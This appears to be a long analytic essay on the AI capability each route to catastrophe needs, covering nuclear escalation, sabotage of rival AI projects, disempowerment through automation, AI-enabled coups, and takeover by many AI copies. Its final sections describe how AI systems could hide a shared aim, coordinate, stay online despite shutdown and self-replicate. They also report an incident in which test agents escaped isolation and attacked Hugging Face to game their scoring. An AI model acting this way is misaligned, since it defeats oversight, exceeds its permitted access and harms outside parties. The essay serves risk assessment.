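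Asia Times reports a forecast by Stupples that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s by learning to predict where submarines will go. It also reports claims in Chinese articles that such a system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Black and Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, reply that this would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target submarines sound. That is a serious obstacle, because better software can't make up for sounds that sensors never recorded.

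Even a 5% chance of each submarine surviving might be enough to deter an attack. If a state had four submarines at sea and their chances were independent, at least one would survive about 19% of the time, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Few leaders would attack at those odds, but the defending state might still not feel safe with an 81% chance of losing all four.

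The danger also varies between states. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* describes China's missile submarines as far noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis, US and allied forces would probably confine the Chinese submarines to protected waters, from which their missiles can't reach most of the United States. China would then depend mainly on land-based mobile missiles, so it could have reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate even if Sanchez and Stefanick are right about submarines in general.

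AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (June 2026) bases its warning on military production rather than sonar. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research and development could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with better AI could then quickly build what it needed for a disarming strike, while its rivals struggled to build countermeasures. Besides finding the weapons, the attacker would have to solve precision strikes and missile defence, which pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats as separate problems.

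Reducing costs that much takes far more capable AI than analysing sonar does, because the AI would have to do or speed up most of the work of engineers and factories. A plateau at the 2026 level would probably prevent such a reduction. It would do much less to stop gradual improvements in detection, since navies could keep adding sensors and training specialised systems on the recordings.

A state's fear of losing its ability to retaliate can raise the risk of war even if the fear is mistaken. A government that doubts its missiles would survive an attack might plan to launch them as soon as it receives a warning, or let local commanders decide. Both policies leave less time to recognise a false alarm like the one in 1983. Modest progress in detection could therefore lead to a war started by a false alarm, long before any state could disarm another.

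### Attacking a rival's AI project

A state might also go to war over AI that its rival hasn't yet built. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect major powers to deter one another from pursuing dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They point out that states already have the incentive for sabotage and the means, such as cyberattacks. They deny advocating attacks, and argue that this deterrence, if carefully maintained, can discourage destabilising projects and prevent escalation.

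*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a promising alternative to an AI race but identifies two weaknesses. Threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation, and they would probably delay AI rather than stop it permanently. The paper also warns that if developers protect their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival would have only missile strikes left to threaten, which would be dangerously unstable. The protections that keep a model away from thieves and terrorists could therefore also remove a rival's less violent options.

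There is a further difficulty with the comparison to nuclear deterrence. A state usually knows when another has used a nuclear weapon, but it may not know how capable the AI in a rival's data centre is, or agree with the rival about when a project becomes intolerable. It has to act on an estimate. In a simple model, an attack looks worthwhile if

p × s × L > C

Attacking a rival is worthwhile for a government if p × s × L is greater than C, where p is the believed chance that the rival's AI will give it decisive superiority, s is the chance that an attack would prevent this, L is the loss if the rival succeeds, and C is the expected loss from attacking, including retaliation. If L is five times C and the attack is certain to work, p has to exceed 20%. If the attack has only an even chance of working, p has to exceed 40%. The ability of existing AI affects this calculation only as evidence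 about p, so whether a single project could gain such a lead matters less than whether a government believes it could.

A plateau lowers p only as fast as the government considering an attack comes to believe in it. Suppose AI has stalled, but a government sees a 50% chance that its rival is secretly making progress towards decisive superiority. It puts the probability of a year without visible progress at 90% if AI has stalled and 60% if the rival is hiding its work. After one such year, its belief in secret progress falls only from 50% to 40%. That belief takes four such years to fall below 20%, so a government with the lower threshold would have a motive to attack for more than three years after AI stopped improving.

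Inspections could shorten this period. If a rival that was hiding progress had only a 30% chance of a quiet year under inspection, the belief would drop to 25% after one year and 10% after two. This assumes that the government trusts the inspectors, which hostile governments often don't. Even a government that accepted that AI had stalled might expect progress to resume.

Most acts of sabotage would kill few people. They would delay a project and perhaps provoke sabotage in return, and many governments would stop there. The conflict would be catastrophic only if it escalated into a nuclear war or a very large conventional one. Such escalation is much more likely after a missile strike on another nuclear power's territory than after a cyberattack on its computers.

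### The requirement

War requires less AI ability than biological misuse or an attack on essential systems, and in one case it requires none. Existing systems are capable enough to contribute to a mistaken escalation, so the risk depends mainly on how much authority governments give them and how much time officials have to check their warnings. Taking away a major power's ability to retaliate is much harder, and the best recent assessments of submarines suggest that AI is not close to making it possible.

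| | Mistaken or faster escalation | Threat to retaliatory forces | Preventive attack or sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability needed | Only enough to persuade officials to rely on it; greater accuracy may lower the risk | Narrow skill in sensing and data analysis to cause fear; far more to make a disarming strike possible, perhaps AI that makes weapons much cheaper to develop and build | None in existing AI; leaders must believe that a rival's future AI will give decisive superiority |
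| Copies and access | One system is enough, if it has a place in warning, advice or command and officials have little time to check it | Enough copies to analyse data from large sensor networks, with access to those networks | No copies need to run; a suspected project is enough |
| Resources of the people | A nuclear-armed state | A nuclear-armed state with many sensors and accurate weapons, facing a rival whose forces are vulnerable or seem so | A state able to sabotage or strike the project, with nuclear weapons on at least one side for the worst outcomes |
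| Severity reached | Ten million deaths or more in a large nuclear exchange; extinction is much less likely | The same, if fear leads to a first strike or to a launch on a false warning | Usually delay and damage with few deaths; ten million or more if retaliation leads to nuclear war |

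## Loss of human influence when AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will carry out arrests. Because they are needed, these people can restrain those in charge by bargaining, striking, resigning or refusing, even where nobody votes. If AI could do their work, this restraint would weaken without any AI plotting against anyone.

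*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep states serving their citizens. It suggests that people overlook the dependence because no society has ever been without it. The nearest real example of a state without it is a *rentier state*, whose government is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such governments rely less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. But even an oil state needs people to staff its police and army, so the example shows only part of what AI might change.

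Replacing workers, soldiers and officials with AI could lead to catastrophe by two routes. In *gradual disempowerment*, competition leads companies, governments and individuals to replace people with AI in one role after another, until humans have little say in how their societies run. This can happen without anyone wanting it, but only if AI replaces people almost everywhere. In a seizure of power, a small group deliberately takes control by using AI in place of the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. This requires AI to replace people in only a few crucial places.

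### How competition could push people out

A company that replaces staff with cheaper AI can undercut its rivals, while one that insists on human review of every decision falls behind. Employers and students who expect AI to replace workers invest less in training, which makes AI look even better by comparison. Kulveit and colleagues note that workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would earn much less in wages, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want.

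Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep a harmful ideology going even after it had ruined the people who held it. AI can already produce songs, stories and arguments in any quantity, but culture would still depend on people unless AI also replaced much of the human audience, which is a long way off. This part of the argument is the hardest to test.

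Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, and AI could replace the officials and police officers who might refuse an unjust order. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant. These changes can reinforce one another. For example, a company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against laws that protect workers.

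Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't reliably get food, energy or land, because AI-run businesses outbid them or because nobody maintains the supply chains that people need. Chin models how lost jobs could lead to absolute disempowerment, with people unable to afford to survive. Only absolute disempowerment would kill people in large numbers, but relative disempowerment could also be a lasting loss of control.

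Kulveit and colleagues are vague about how much replacement it takes for humans to lose influence. They write of competitive machine alternatives to humans in "almost all societal functions", but they don't say what happens if AI takes over most functions and stops there. A plateau could produce that situation, which economists have studied.

### Why automating 90% of tasks may fall short

Whether people stay necessary depends on how the work AI does combines with the work it can't do. Suppose that output requires every task in fixed proportions, so that extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. Economists call such tasks strict *complements*. The simplest production function of this kind is

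Y = min( L / (1 − I), K / I )

Y is output, L is hours of human work, K is hours of machine work, and I is the share of tasks that machines do. Output equals the smaller of the two terms, so whichever kind of work runs short limits output. If machines do 90% of tasks, one hour of human work and nine hours of machine work produce ten units of output.

Suppose also that machines are plentiful, that an hour of machine work costs 0.1 units of output, and that workers receive whatever is left after paying for the machines. The hourly wage is then (1 − 0.1 × I) / (1 − I).

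| Share of tasks automated | Output per hour of human work | Hourly wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 | 95% |
| 90% | 10 | 9.1 | 91% |
| 99% | 100 | 90.1 | 90% |
| 100% | Human hours no longer limit output | 0.1 | Close to zero as machines multiply |

Automation makes workers richer until machines can do every task. Until then, each extra unit of output needs some human time, which is scarce. Afterwards, nobody will pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, and the wage falls to a tenth of its level before automation.

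If machine and human work are perfect *substitutes*, output is the sum of the two (Y = L + K), and people have no such protection at any stage. An hour of machine work replaces an hour of human work, so the hourly wage can't exceed the price of an hour of machine work. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) describes this as the case in which AI displaces workers directly.

Most economies lie between these extremes. The *elasticity of substitution*, e, measures how easily one kind of work can stand in for another. It is zero for strict complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. Leaving out its terms for productivity, the function in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) is

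Y = [ (1 − I)^(1/e) × L^((e−1)/e) + I^(1/e) × K^((e−1)/e) ]^(e/(e−1))

When the elasticity e is below one, output has a ceiling however many machines people build. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is about 18 times the output of an economy without machines if e is 0.2, and 100 times if e is 0.5. As output nears the ceiling, further machines add almost nothing and most of the income goes to workers. When e is exactly one, there is no ceiling. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) shows that workers' share of income then equals the share of tasks they still do, so automating 90% of tasks would leave them with 10% of income.

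Wages can also rise while workers' share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which more AI lowers workers' share once the elasticity exceeds one, but lowers wages only once it exceeds about three. Between those values, workers get richer while their share of the economy shrinks, which is how Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment. Rising wages would therefore not prove that people were keeping their influence.

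Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks that strong complements are common. He calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links", and argues that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model on this idea. According to a summary from Princeton (2026), the model has three possible outcomes. If machines eventually do everything, workers' share of income falls to zero. If people keep some set of tasks permanently, the share going to owners of capital falls to zero. In the baseline case, human tasks dwindle but never run out, and owners of capital keep about a third of income.

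The model's pace comes from a century of data. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) gives the elasticity as 0.2 and the automation rate as about 2% a year. If that means 2% of the remaining tasks, automating 90% of them would take about 114 years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that output in the model is only 4% higher by 2040, and attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor objects that AI may be much more general than earlier machines, and that the elasticity stops mattering once AI has removed the weak links.

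That is a good reason to doubt the forecast if AI keeps improving, since the machines of the past century each did a narrow range of jobs. It is a much weaker reason if AI stops improving. If a plateau left even a few essential tasks that only humans could do, those tasks would remain weak links in the economy, and people would still be needed.

This protection is incomplete. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can fall before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than people accumulate capital, because labour then becomes too abundant. The table is also based on the assumption that any displaced worker can do the remaining tasks. If only surgeons and electricians could do those tasks, they would be rich and powerful, but most other people would not. Workers as a group could then receive 91% of income while the majority lost their influence.

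### What has happened to jobs so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's data to follow 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026, and found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. Employment at these firms had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

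Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer beginners instead of dismissing people, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

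AI may not be the main cause. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, so a change in how companies hire for remote work could produce the same pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with data on remote work by occupation and still found the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

Other findings cast more doubt on how much of the gap AI explains. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the occupations had already diverged around the time of the pandemic, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. The Stanford institute SIEPR says other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing fits poorly with AI as the cause, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of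 that year. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has established how much, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

Even if AI caused the whole decline, it would be far from disempowerment. The decline affects beginners in some occupations, and the researchers found it in employment, not in base pay. A long decline in entry-level hiring could still matter more than its size suggests, because beginners who never get hired don't become the experienced staff that companies need later.

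Figures on AI use are even weaker evidence of replacement. Surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite put use among US workers at close to 50%, but using AI for a task such as drafting a letter doesn't mean a worker has been replaced. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't also has problems, because adopters differ in other ways, use is poorly measured, and an adopter can take business from a competitor that has never used AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. Those measures would be closer to what this route requires.

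### Seizing power without accomplices

A group that wants to overthrow a government needs some people to take part and many others to stand aside. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could reduce both needs. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. The head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that later pass security tests and enter military service. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

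Replacing only some of the people can make a large difference. Suppose a leader's plan needs 20 officers to obey an illegal order, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The plan then succeeds only 12% of the time. If obedient machines replace 15 of the officers, it succeeds 59% of the time. Real officers watch one another, so their choices aren't independent, and one public refusal can lead to many more. Replacing the officers most likely to be the first to refuse is therefore especially useful to the leader.

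Small forces have often been enough to seize power. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana. The rest of the army stood aside, which soldiers may do out of fear, confusion or a belief that the plotters have support. These cases are a poor guide to established democracies, where coups are rare because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. There, a small force of machines might meet armed resistance, so the plotters would need more machines or a way to disable everyone else's machines.

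The paths to a coup require very different levels of ability. If the army has already bought autonomous weapons that obey one person even when the orders are illegal, that person needs no further technical skill. Hiding an AI's loyalties from expert auditors is harder, and Davidson and colleagues say that today's methods for making AI deceptive produce only basic, easily discovered deception. Hacking many kinds of military system at once requires a large lead in cyber capability. Secretly building a private army requires the most ability, because AI and robots would have to design and manufacture it without human workers who might report it.

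Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack, and say all three dangers depend on AI far more capable than today's. The minimum capability needed is probably lower than the level they consider. Superhuman AI would make every path easier, but an armed robot doesn't have to plan better than a general to guard a building and obey its owner.

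A leader can also take power gradually without any military AI. Elected leaders in several countries have removed the checks on their power from within the system. AI could help such a leader find gaps in the constitution, write propaganda and identify opponents. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI would do the work of the missing staff. This requires only competent office work in large quantities, which is much closer to what AI can do now. The leader would still depend on human soldiers and police, who could change sides.

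A coup in one country could become a lasting loss of control for humanity if that country led in AI by enough to dominate the others and the new rulers used AI to stay in power indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues consider both possible, but dominating other countries requires a lead that rivals can't close. A plateau would make such a lead less likely, because rivals could catch up once the leader stopped advancing.

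### Surveillance needs less than soldiers

Watching a population is a much easier task for AI than controlling it by force. Software can sort messages, recordings and camera images without having to act in the physical world, and it can make many mistakes and still be useful to a repressive government. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 50 million are organising against the government. A system that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else produces a list of about 509,000 names, of whom fewer than 2% are organisers. A fair court couldn't use that list, but a government willing to question or frighten half a million people could, because it reduces the number of people the police have to watch by 99%.

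Some governments have spied on their opponents without advanced AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) cites the hacking of opposition politicians' phones in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against activists in Poland, both democracies. With language models, governments can also read everything that such tools collect. Surveillance lets a small loyal police force do the work of a larger one, but somebody still has to make the arrests, so it doesn't help a government whose police refuse to act at all.

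To replace police and soldiers, machines would have to work reliably in the field. They would have to climb stairs, tell fighters from bystanders, keep working when an enemy jams their signals, and hold prisoners as well as shoot. A flying drone can kill without most of these skills, but it can't search a house or run a checkpoint. Machines also need fuel, ammunition and repairs. If several hundred human technicians keep the force running, those technicians could refuse to cooperate, just as soldiers could.

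Technical limits may be a bigger obstacle than cost to replacing soldiers with robots. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate, which mass production could bring below $1. They accept that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all physical tasks. If general AI ability plateaued at its 2026 level, mass surveillance would still be possible, but replacing an army would probably be impossible for some time. The judgement about armies is less certain, because engineers could still improve specialised robots.

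### Smaller harms that add up

Vredenburgh raised an accumulative risk, in which small harms build up until a shock causes a collapse. This risk doesn't require AI to replace most people or help anyone seize power.

Kasirzadeh describes a scenario set in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People no longer trust official information, so governments can't restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier harms would have caused this alone, but together they left nobody able to contain the attack.

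Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast people repair the damage. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, AI takes away 6 points a year, and people restore a tenth of the total loss each year. The loss then levels off at 60 points. If people restore only a twentieth, resilience runs out after about 35 years. Steady harm therefore uses up a society's resilience only if it outpaces repair, most plausibly by damaging the ability to repair, for instance by destroying the trust that people need to act together.

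Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback loops that only ever make things worse and for leaving out the protest, regulation and changes of attitude that a visible decline would provoke. Kasirzadeh addresses a related objection, that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the spread of Covid-19 as an example. But economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic, so the example also counts against her.

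Most of the harms in the scenario need little AI ability. The exceptions are the pathogens that small private laboratories make with AI and the attack itself, which cuts power on three continents at once. No public evidence shows that AI can carry out such an attack, but a war or a natural pandemic could be the final shock instead. Jones similarly argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because breaking one link can stop everything that depends on it. The accumulative route may therefore require little AI capability, but nobody has shown that harms of this size build up faster than people can repair them, and a plateau would give people more time to do so.

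### Whether people could keep or regain control

The owners of AI systems could keep making the decisions. Shareholders receive the profits of an automated company and can dismiss its managers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and that owners who insist on overseeing it will lose to competitors who don't. Owners might then receive the income without controlling much. If a few thousand shareholders did stay in charge, AI would not rule, but nearly everyone else would still have lost their influence, because most people own little.

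Voters could tax the owners and share out the money. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens could still lose political influence, because they would depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes. The experience of oil-producing countries suggests that this danger is real but not inevitable. Norway, for example, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Timing probably matters a great deal, because people can demand lasting rights or a share of ownership most effectively while the economy still depends on their work.

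The law could also reserve some work for humans. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* quotes a scenario from Korinek and Suh in which society keeps jobs such as priest and judge for people even though machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing after full automation becomes possible. Similar rules could protect against coups. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough military AI to take over.

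Laws that keep people in these jobs may not survive competition between states. A country that keeps human soldiers may fear a rival that doesn't, and in a crisis governments may drop the rules. The strength of this pressure depends on how good AI has become. If replacing people saves 5%, a country can afford to keep them, just as countries already bear the cost of many labour laws. If machines do the work better at a hundredth of the cost, refusing to use them could mean losing a war. Law is therefore a much better defence if AI plateaus only slightly above human ability than if it plateaus far above it.

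Jedlička's criticism also suggests that people who lost influence would fight to get it back. People have resisted and redirected earlier technologies, and he expects the same mechanisms to make AI's path branch or reverse. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that past resistance relied on the powers that AI takes away. A strike by workers whom nobody needs costs their employer nothing, and a government with automated police may not fear a revolt.

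Both could be right at different stages. While essential work or the use of force still depends on people, they can reverse most of what they have lost, though perhaps only through the serious social conflict that Jedlička also expects. Reversal becomes much harder once machines do both, or once nobody remembers how to do the work without them. The order of replacement also matters, since soldiers can still side with the public if AI replaces officials first. A lasting loss of influence therefore requires more capable machines than a temporary one.

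### The requirement

To replace people in nearly all work, or to replace an army, AI would have to be much more capable than the evidence up to late 2026 shows. AI can already help a government watch its citizens, and could help an elected leader weaken the checks on their power. A lasting, worldwide loss of human control would require much more capable AI, unless human-level AI systems also pursued their own goals.

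| | Gradual disempowerment | Seizure of power by a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Ability needed | Nearly all essential work, physical work included, at lower cost than people; less if AI and human work are close substitutes | Surveillance and office work to strengthen a regime that still has human forces; reliable armed machines to do without them |
| Copies and access | Enough to replace most workers and officials, with authority to make decisions in companies and governments | Thousands of copies for surveillance; for a coup by force, control of enough military machines to deter or disable the rest |
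| Resources of the people | No group has to intend it; companies and states need the capital to automate and rivals that push them to | A head of state, senior officers or the leaders of a top AI company, with access that others lack |
| Severity reached | Lasting loss of control if people can no longer do essential work or resist; many deaths, and possibly extinction, if they also lose access to food and energy | Usually tyranny in one country; lasting loss of control for humanity if that country dominates the others and the regime can't be removed |

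## Takeover by many AI systems of human ability

*Human-level AI* here means AI that can do nearly all work done at a computer about as well as a skilled professional. If one such system turned against people, it would be in much the same position as one clever person with an internet connection, and a government could probably deal with it. The worry is that there could be many such systems.

In a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity combined, meaning they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He compares these systems to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks anyone who would find that alarming should also be alarmed by a similar number of AI systems with the same aim. He considers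 only whether the systems could succeed, not why they might have that aim.

### How many copies could run

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, and once training is over the same computers can run copies. Karnofsky assumed that it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train the first human-level AI and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run one copy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

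The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, or about 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could also look for ways to run more copies on each. A reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky replied that an AI this valuable would soon attract that much money again.

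His inputs came from a forecast in which such AI arrives around 2036. Better figures now exist for the number of computers and the cost of running a model, although the most detailed ones concern GPT-5, a model from August 2025 that fell well short of human level. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* makes these assumptions:

- OpenAI had computing power equal to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models. At 5% to 30% of peak speed, they perform about 10²⁵ operations a day.
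- GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations for each token. Together with an estimate based on the number of messages people send, this gives about 19 trillion tokens a day.
- A person's eight-hour working day is worth about 240,000 tokens, judging by the speed of human thought, or 0.8 to 8 million, judging by what GPT-5 uses on software tasks that take people that long.

The result is about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. That is about 15 workers per chip, a ratio that can be applied to larger stocks of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips OpenAI was using for all purposes in December 2025, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many were operating worldwide.

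| Computers | H100 equivalents | Workers, middle estimate | Workers, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 480,000 | 7 million | 400,000 to 300 million |
| All the chips OpenAI used, December 2025 | 1.74 million | 25 million | 1.5 million to 1.1 billion |
| All AI chips operating in the world, end of 2025 | 16 million | 230 million | 13 million to 10 billion |
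| The same, if the stock triples in 2026 as it did in 2025 | 48 million | 700 million | 40 million to 30 billion |

Karnofsky expected a single developer to have 300 million AI copies. Because the copies would work around the clock, they would equal about 900 million people working eight hours a day. By the middle estimate, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 would support somewhat fewer workers than that. If OpenAI's computing power kept quadrupling every year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, the company would reach 900 million on its own in mid-2028.

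The weakest assumption is how much computation each AI worker would need. An AI might reach human level only by reasoning at great length about every problem. If that took 100 times as much computation as GPT-5 uses, the world's chips at the end of 2025 would have supported only 2.3 million workers. But developers keep reducing the computation needed to run a model of a given ability. They could continue to do so during a plateau, while chip makers added to the stock, so the number of copies would keep growing.

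If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* argues that once an AI is capable enough that a million copies could take over, a million copies will soon be running. That seems right for models that take as little computation to run as today's, but much less certain for one that needs 100 times as much.

### Power without superior intelligence

Cappelen and colleagues use "supernumerosity", a term from Bales and co-authors, for power that AI systems get from their numbers rather than from superintelligence. The systems in their scenario already control weapons and much of the economy, while the systems in Karnofsky's may start with only an internet connection and so need more skill to gain as much power.

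Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argue that AI could become unstoppable without reaching human level. They call an AI technology *prepotent* if using it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. They name three abilities that might each be enough to make an AI prepotent: doing science and engineering better than all the world's top experts together, copying itself and consuming resources too fast for people to intervene, and persuading nations to give up control of their resources.

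Their example for copying is a virus, which can kill a far more intelligent animal because it only has to get past the immune system. The comparison shows that general intelligence isn't always necessary, but it makes copying look easier than it is for AI. The animal's cells contain everything a virus needs to copy itself, whereas software can spread only to existing computers, and only the most powerful of those can run a large model. Once the model had filled them, it would need factories to make more computers.

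The scientific ability is far above that of any one expert, but a large enough number of human-level systems might have it collectively. Adding researchers doesn't speed up science in proportion, though, because experiments take time and many researchers would pursue the same ideas.

### What numbers alone do not supply

Hundreds of millions of capable AI systems would threaten nobody if they all did as people asked. To take over, they would also need the following, each of which demands some ability:

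- **A shared aim contrary to human interests.** Each system has to keep the aim from one task to the next and hide it from people who test for it.
- **Coordination.** The systems have to find one another, divide the work and settle disagreements without alerting anyone who could stop them.
- **Continued access to computers.** They have to keep running after people start looking for them, either on machines they control or by deceiving the owners.
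- **Money.** They have to earn or steal enough to pay for computers and human helpers, and get past the identity checks of banks and suppliers.
- **A physical base that runs without human help.** They need machines that can generate power, make chips and repair other machines.

Researchers disagree about how capable AI must be for people to lose control of it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) report in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that some definitions of loss of control require superintelligence, while Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". They suggest limiting an AI's access and permissions, because researchers still understand too little about how its abilities and inclinations contribute to a loss of control. According to TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, AI systems in powerful positions would need long-term planning,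 awareness of their own situation and political strategy to take over together.

The shared aim is the least certain item, and greater ability doesn't guarantee it. Karnofsky assumes it for the sake of argument. His readers asked why systems built for different purposes wouldn't have goals as varied as people's, and whether even a small difference might break up an alliance. He replied that the answer isn't clear, but that developers may train AI systems so similarly that the systems resemble one another more than they resemble people.

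A plot can also be harder to hide when more systems know about it. Suppose each one independently has a one in a thousand chance of revealing it. With 1,000 systems, the plot has a 37% chance of staying secret, and with 10,000 it has almost none. Copies of one model are likely to behave alike, though, so the real chance of secrecy could be much higher. The systems may also not need to plot in advance. Karnofsky compares a takeover to a revolution, in which most people hold back until they see that others are joining and that they might win.

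### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents organised themselves on a large scale for a few days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

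Nobody had told the agents to cooperate. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, which passed some of it on. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, occasionally under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. METR judges that the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

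This is strong evidence that coordination doesn't require human-level AI. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some agents refused, including one that readers discussing the *Brief independent investigation* online praised for calling the attack malicious and taking no part.

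The incident is much weaker evidence about aims. The agents shared a goal because OpenAI had given them the same kind of test, and that goal was to pass the test, not to gain power over people. But they also joined because they were generally inclined to help their "peers", which is closer to what a takeover would need. METR did not examine whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. All the agents came from one company, so the incident doesn't show that rival companies' systems would work together.

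The attack also did not last long. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR identified, and the attack soon faded. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. By then, the agents had not found a general way to cheat the scoring. OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its own systems after that date, but METR did not investigate those events, so the group may have lasted longer than the attack.

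### Staying online and paying for it

AI agents would have to copy themselves to other computers to keep running after their developer decided to shut them down. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from AISI, tests skills in four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's parameters, setting up copies on new computers, and staying there for long periods. The first five models AISI tested completed many of the tasks but often failed to pass identity checks or to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication.

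Scores have since risen quickly. Success on UK AISI's tests of self-replication skills rose from under 5% to over 60% in the two years to 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI warns that this improvement occurred only in controlled, simplified environments. It tests the skills separately and does not claim that a model with all of them could replicate from start to finish. The results are about a year old and today's models are probably better, but nobody appears to have published a test against defenders trying to remove the copies.

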